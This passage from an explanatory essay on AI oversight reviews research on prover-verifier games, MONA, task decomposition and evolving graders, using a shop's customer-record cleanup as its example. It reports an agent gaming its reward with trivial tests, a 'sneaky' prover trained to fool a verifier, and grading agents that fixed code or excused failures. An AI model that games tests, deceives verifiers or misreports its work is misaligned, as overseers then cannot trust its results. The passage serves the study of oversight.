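An overseer can also ask for work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that a model trained only to get school mathematics problems right began to write solutions that people struggled to judge. They tried a different method, which repeats two steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.
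2. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong but convince it anyway.

In the next round, the verifier also trains on the latest tricks. If v(x, z) is the verifier's score for solution z to problem x, the ideal result is

v(x, z) = 1 for every correct solution the helpful prover writes

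v(x, z) = 0 for every wrong solution

The first condition rules out false rejects of the helpful prover's work, and the second rules out false accepts. Real models only approach this.

People given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training progressed, even though the verifier used in training was only a small model. The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training with the method became unstable, which suggests that an overseer can be too weak for the method to help.

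Writing for the verifier also made the prover less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that it was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They split the work between a solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which keeps the answer but rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translator on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary method.

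The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suggest that the ordinary method may have done badly because its prover couldn't reason before writing. But the division of labor makes sense. The shop's agent could match records by any method, and a second model could give a short reason for each merge that an employee could look up.

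Both methods need problems with known answers for training. The shop has some, such as customers who have confirmed that they registered twice. But it has no known answers for the records that nobody can settle, and the owner most needs help with those.

### Approving steps before seeing the results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit which plans an agent can learn. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for the rewards that follow, even if the agent earned them in a way nobody anticipated. With MONA, each action gets credit only for

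immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. She makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to her in advance.

In one of their experiments, an agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, wrote the tests for its own work. It read a programming task, wrote ten tests, and then wrote the code. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, regardless of how much they covered, and then for code that passed them.

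With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all had the same expected output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good tests it had never seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Both methods used exactly the same rewards and differed only in which actions got credit for them. An example with invented numbers shows how this matters:

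| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Credit to the tests in ordinary training | Credit to the tests with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Trivial | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.85 |

The overseer slightly prefers the thorough tests, but ordinary training favors the trivial ones because they make the next step easier. If she couldn't tell the two kinds apart, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either. An overseer training an agent to propose tests should therefore reward each proposal on its merits and give it no credit for the passes that follow.

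MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so the agent could still write code that looks up the expected answers. The approval also has to be based on a forecast of the result. In another experiment, the hacking returned when the researchers based approval on the actual result that a frozen copy of a model produced from the agent's work.

The method also rules out good ideas that the overseer can't follow. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. They advise an overseer who does use it to make each step as large as she can evaluate accurately.

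### Dividing a task until each part can be checked

An overseer who can judge only small pieces of work could divide every job into small pieces. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests this. It defines verifiability as how difficult and costly it is to check a task's outcome. A mathematical proof is easy to verify, while open-ended research needs either an agent the overseer trusts or a lot of human effort.

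Their rule, "contract-first decomposition", is to delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the overseer's system keeps dividing the task until each part can be checked with an available method, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

Tomašev and colleagues list four ways to check a part:

- The overseer inspects the result.
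- An outside auditor inspects it.
- The agent supplies a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran correctly on particular data.
- Several agents judge the result, and those that agree with the majority get paid.

The last two leave a lot unchecked. A cryptographic proof could show that the agreed merging script ran on the shop's records, but not that the script was right. Paying for agreement also rewards agents when they make the same mistake. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, models from three companies often agreed on the wrong prediction.

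When one agent hires another, Tomašev and colleagues think each party should check the work it commissioned. The overseer checks her own agent's work and looks for signed evidence that it checked its subcontractor's. She can then benefit from checks she couldn't do herself, as long as the agent doing them is competent.

The proposal is a framework without experiments. It could fail if the parts pass their own checks but don't work together, like the database features in SpecBench. Small risks also add up. If a job has 20 parts and each has an independent 2% chance of being bad but passing, the chance that at least one bad part gets through is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The whole job still needs a test, and that may be the test the overseer couldn't judge.

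Some questions also stay just as hard in a smaller task. The owner could divide her four million records by city, but somebody would still have to decide whether two records with the same name and different addresses belong to one customer who moved.

### Graders that improve along with the agent

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that coding agents can now produce complex software easily, and that checking it reliably has become the harder problem. This undermines Leike and colleagues' starting assumption that judging work is easier than doing it.

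The team argues that every test only approximates what people want. Training rewards whatever passes, including work that exploits the difference between the test and what people want, and a stronger agent finds more ways to exploit it. Even if the agent doesn't cheat, a test stops being useful for training once the agent passes it every time. The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective and that graders have to keep improving as agents do.

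It also explains why no single grader is good enough. Unit tests are inexpensive and fairly hard to fool, but they cover little of what people want. AI judges are also inexpensive and can cover more, but a strong agent can exploit them. Human experts cover a lot and are hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them.

The conclusion is too strong for some kinds of work. A program that checks formal proofs stays just as reliable as the agents writing the proofs improve, so the same checker can be used for years if people have stated the right theorem. The argument is much more convincing for software, where the specification leaves out most of the details.

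The Qwen Team built an agent for large software projects that writes the acceptance test after seeing the work. It turns the specification into a checklist, inspects and runs the project, and reports an overall score and the share of items that pass. The team compared the agent's scores with the results of existing test suites on 104 projects, with up to four attempts at each.

Early versions of the inspecting agent often read the code without running it. Others fixed bugs in the project before grading it, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or made excuses for failures. Better instructions raised the share of projects for which it picked the best attempt from 57.9% to 67.4%. More detailed rules then lowered the share to 59.6%, apparently because the model couldn't follow them all. An overseer who finds a fault in a grader therefore shouldn't assume that another rule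 will fix it.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate inspector, picking the best attempt 70.4% of the time. Its overall score correlated slightly better with the existing tests than its checklist did (0.71 versus 0.66). One likely reason is that a checklist weights every item equally, so a missing help page counts as much as a broken login.

The team also used an inspecting agent to choose training examples for a smaller model:

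| Training examples | Number | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.41 |
| Random sample | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Chosen by the inspecting agent | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All available examples | 19,050 | 24.75 |

Training on the examples the agent filtered scored about two points higher than training on a random sample of the same size. Training on the full set gave the best result but took about 40% more steps than the filtered set. After a similar amount of training, the full set had reached only 21.15. The filter therefore saved training time, but more data could make up for its absence. The experiment also doesn't test the team's main claim, because the inspecting agent didn't improve as the model learned.

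### Keeping a changing grader honest

A grader that keeps changing may drift away from what people wanted. Suppose the shop's grader gets a new rule whenever an agent finds a loophole. After 30 revisions that each seemed reasonable, it may check email addresses and phone numbers strictly but no longer detect lost orders. The owner also can't compare agents against a fixed standard, since a higher pass rate may only mean that the grader became easier to pass.

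The danger is greater if AI models write the revisions, because an AI judge's approval can rise without the work improving, as it did in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

One reply is that people can regularly check the grader on cases they can judge. The owner could phone customers to find out whether each of 200 pairs of records belongs to the same person, then test every new version of the grader on those pairs. She would reject any version that accepts more wrong merges than the last one. She should keep these pairs out of training and replace them from time to time, or the grader may become accurate only on them.

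This would catch a large drift but not a small one. If the grader accepts none of 200 wrong merges, its false accept rate could still be about 1.5%, since a grader with that rate would reject all 200 about one time in 20. At the start, the agent proposed a standard of fewer than one wrong merge in 10,000. To confirm that directly with the same confidence, she would have to check about 30,000 merges and find no mistakes.

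The cases people can judge are likely to be the easier ones, so a grader could agree with the owner on all of them and still be wrong about the rest. The owner can reduce this risk by creating hard cases whose answers she knows. For example, she could copy a real customer's record, change the name and address as if the customer had married and moved, and check whether the grader reports an error when an agent fails to merge the two records.

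Kenton and colleagues similarly chose mathematics so that they could check the judge against the true answers. In their view, the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to work without such answers. In the meantime, the owner can keep mistakes reversible, as she did by saving a copy of the old database. If the agent links duplicate records instead of deleting any, she can separate two customers linked by mistake when one complains.
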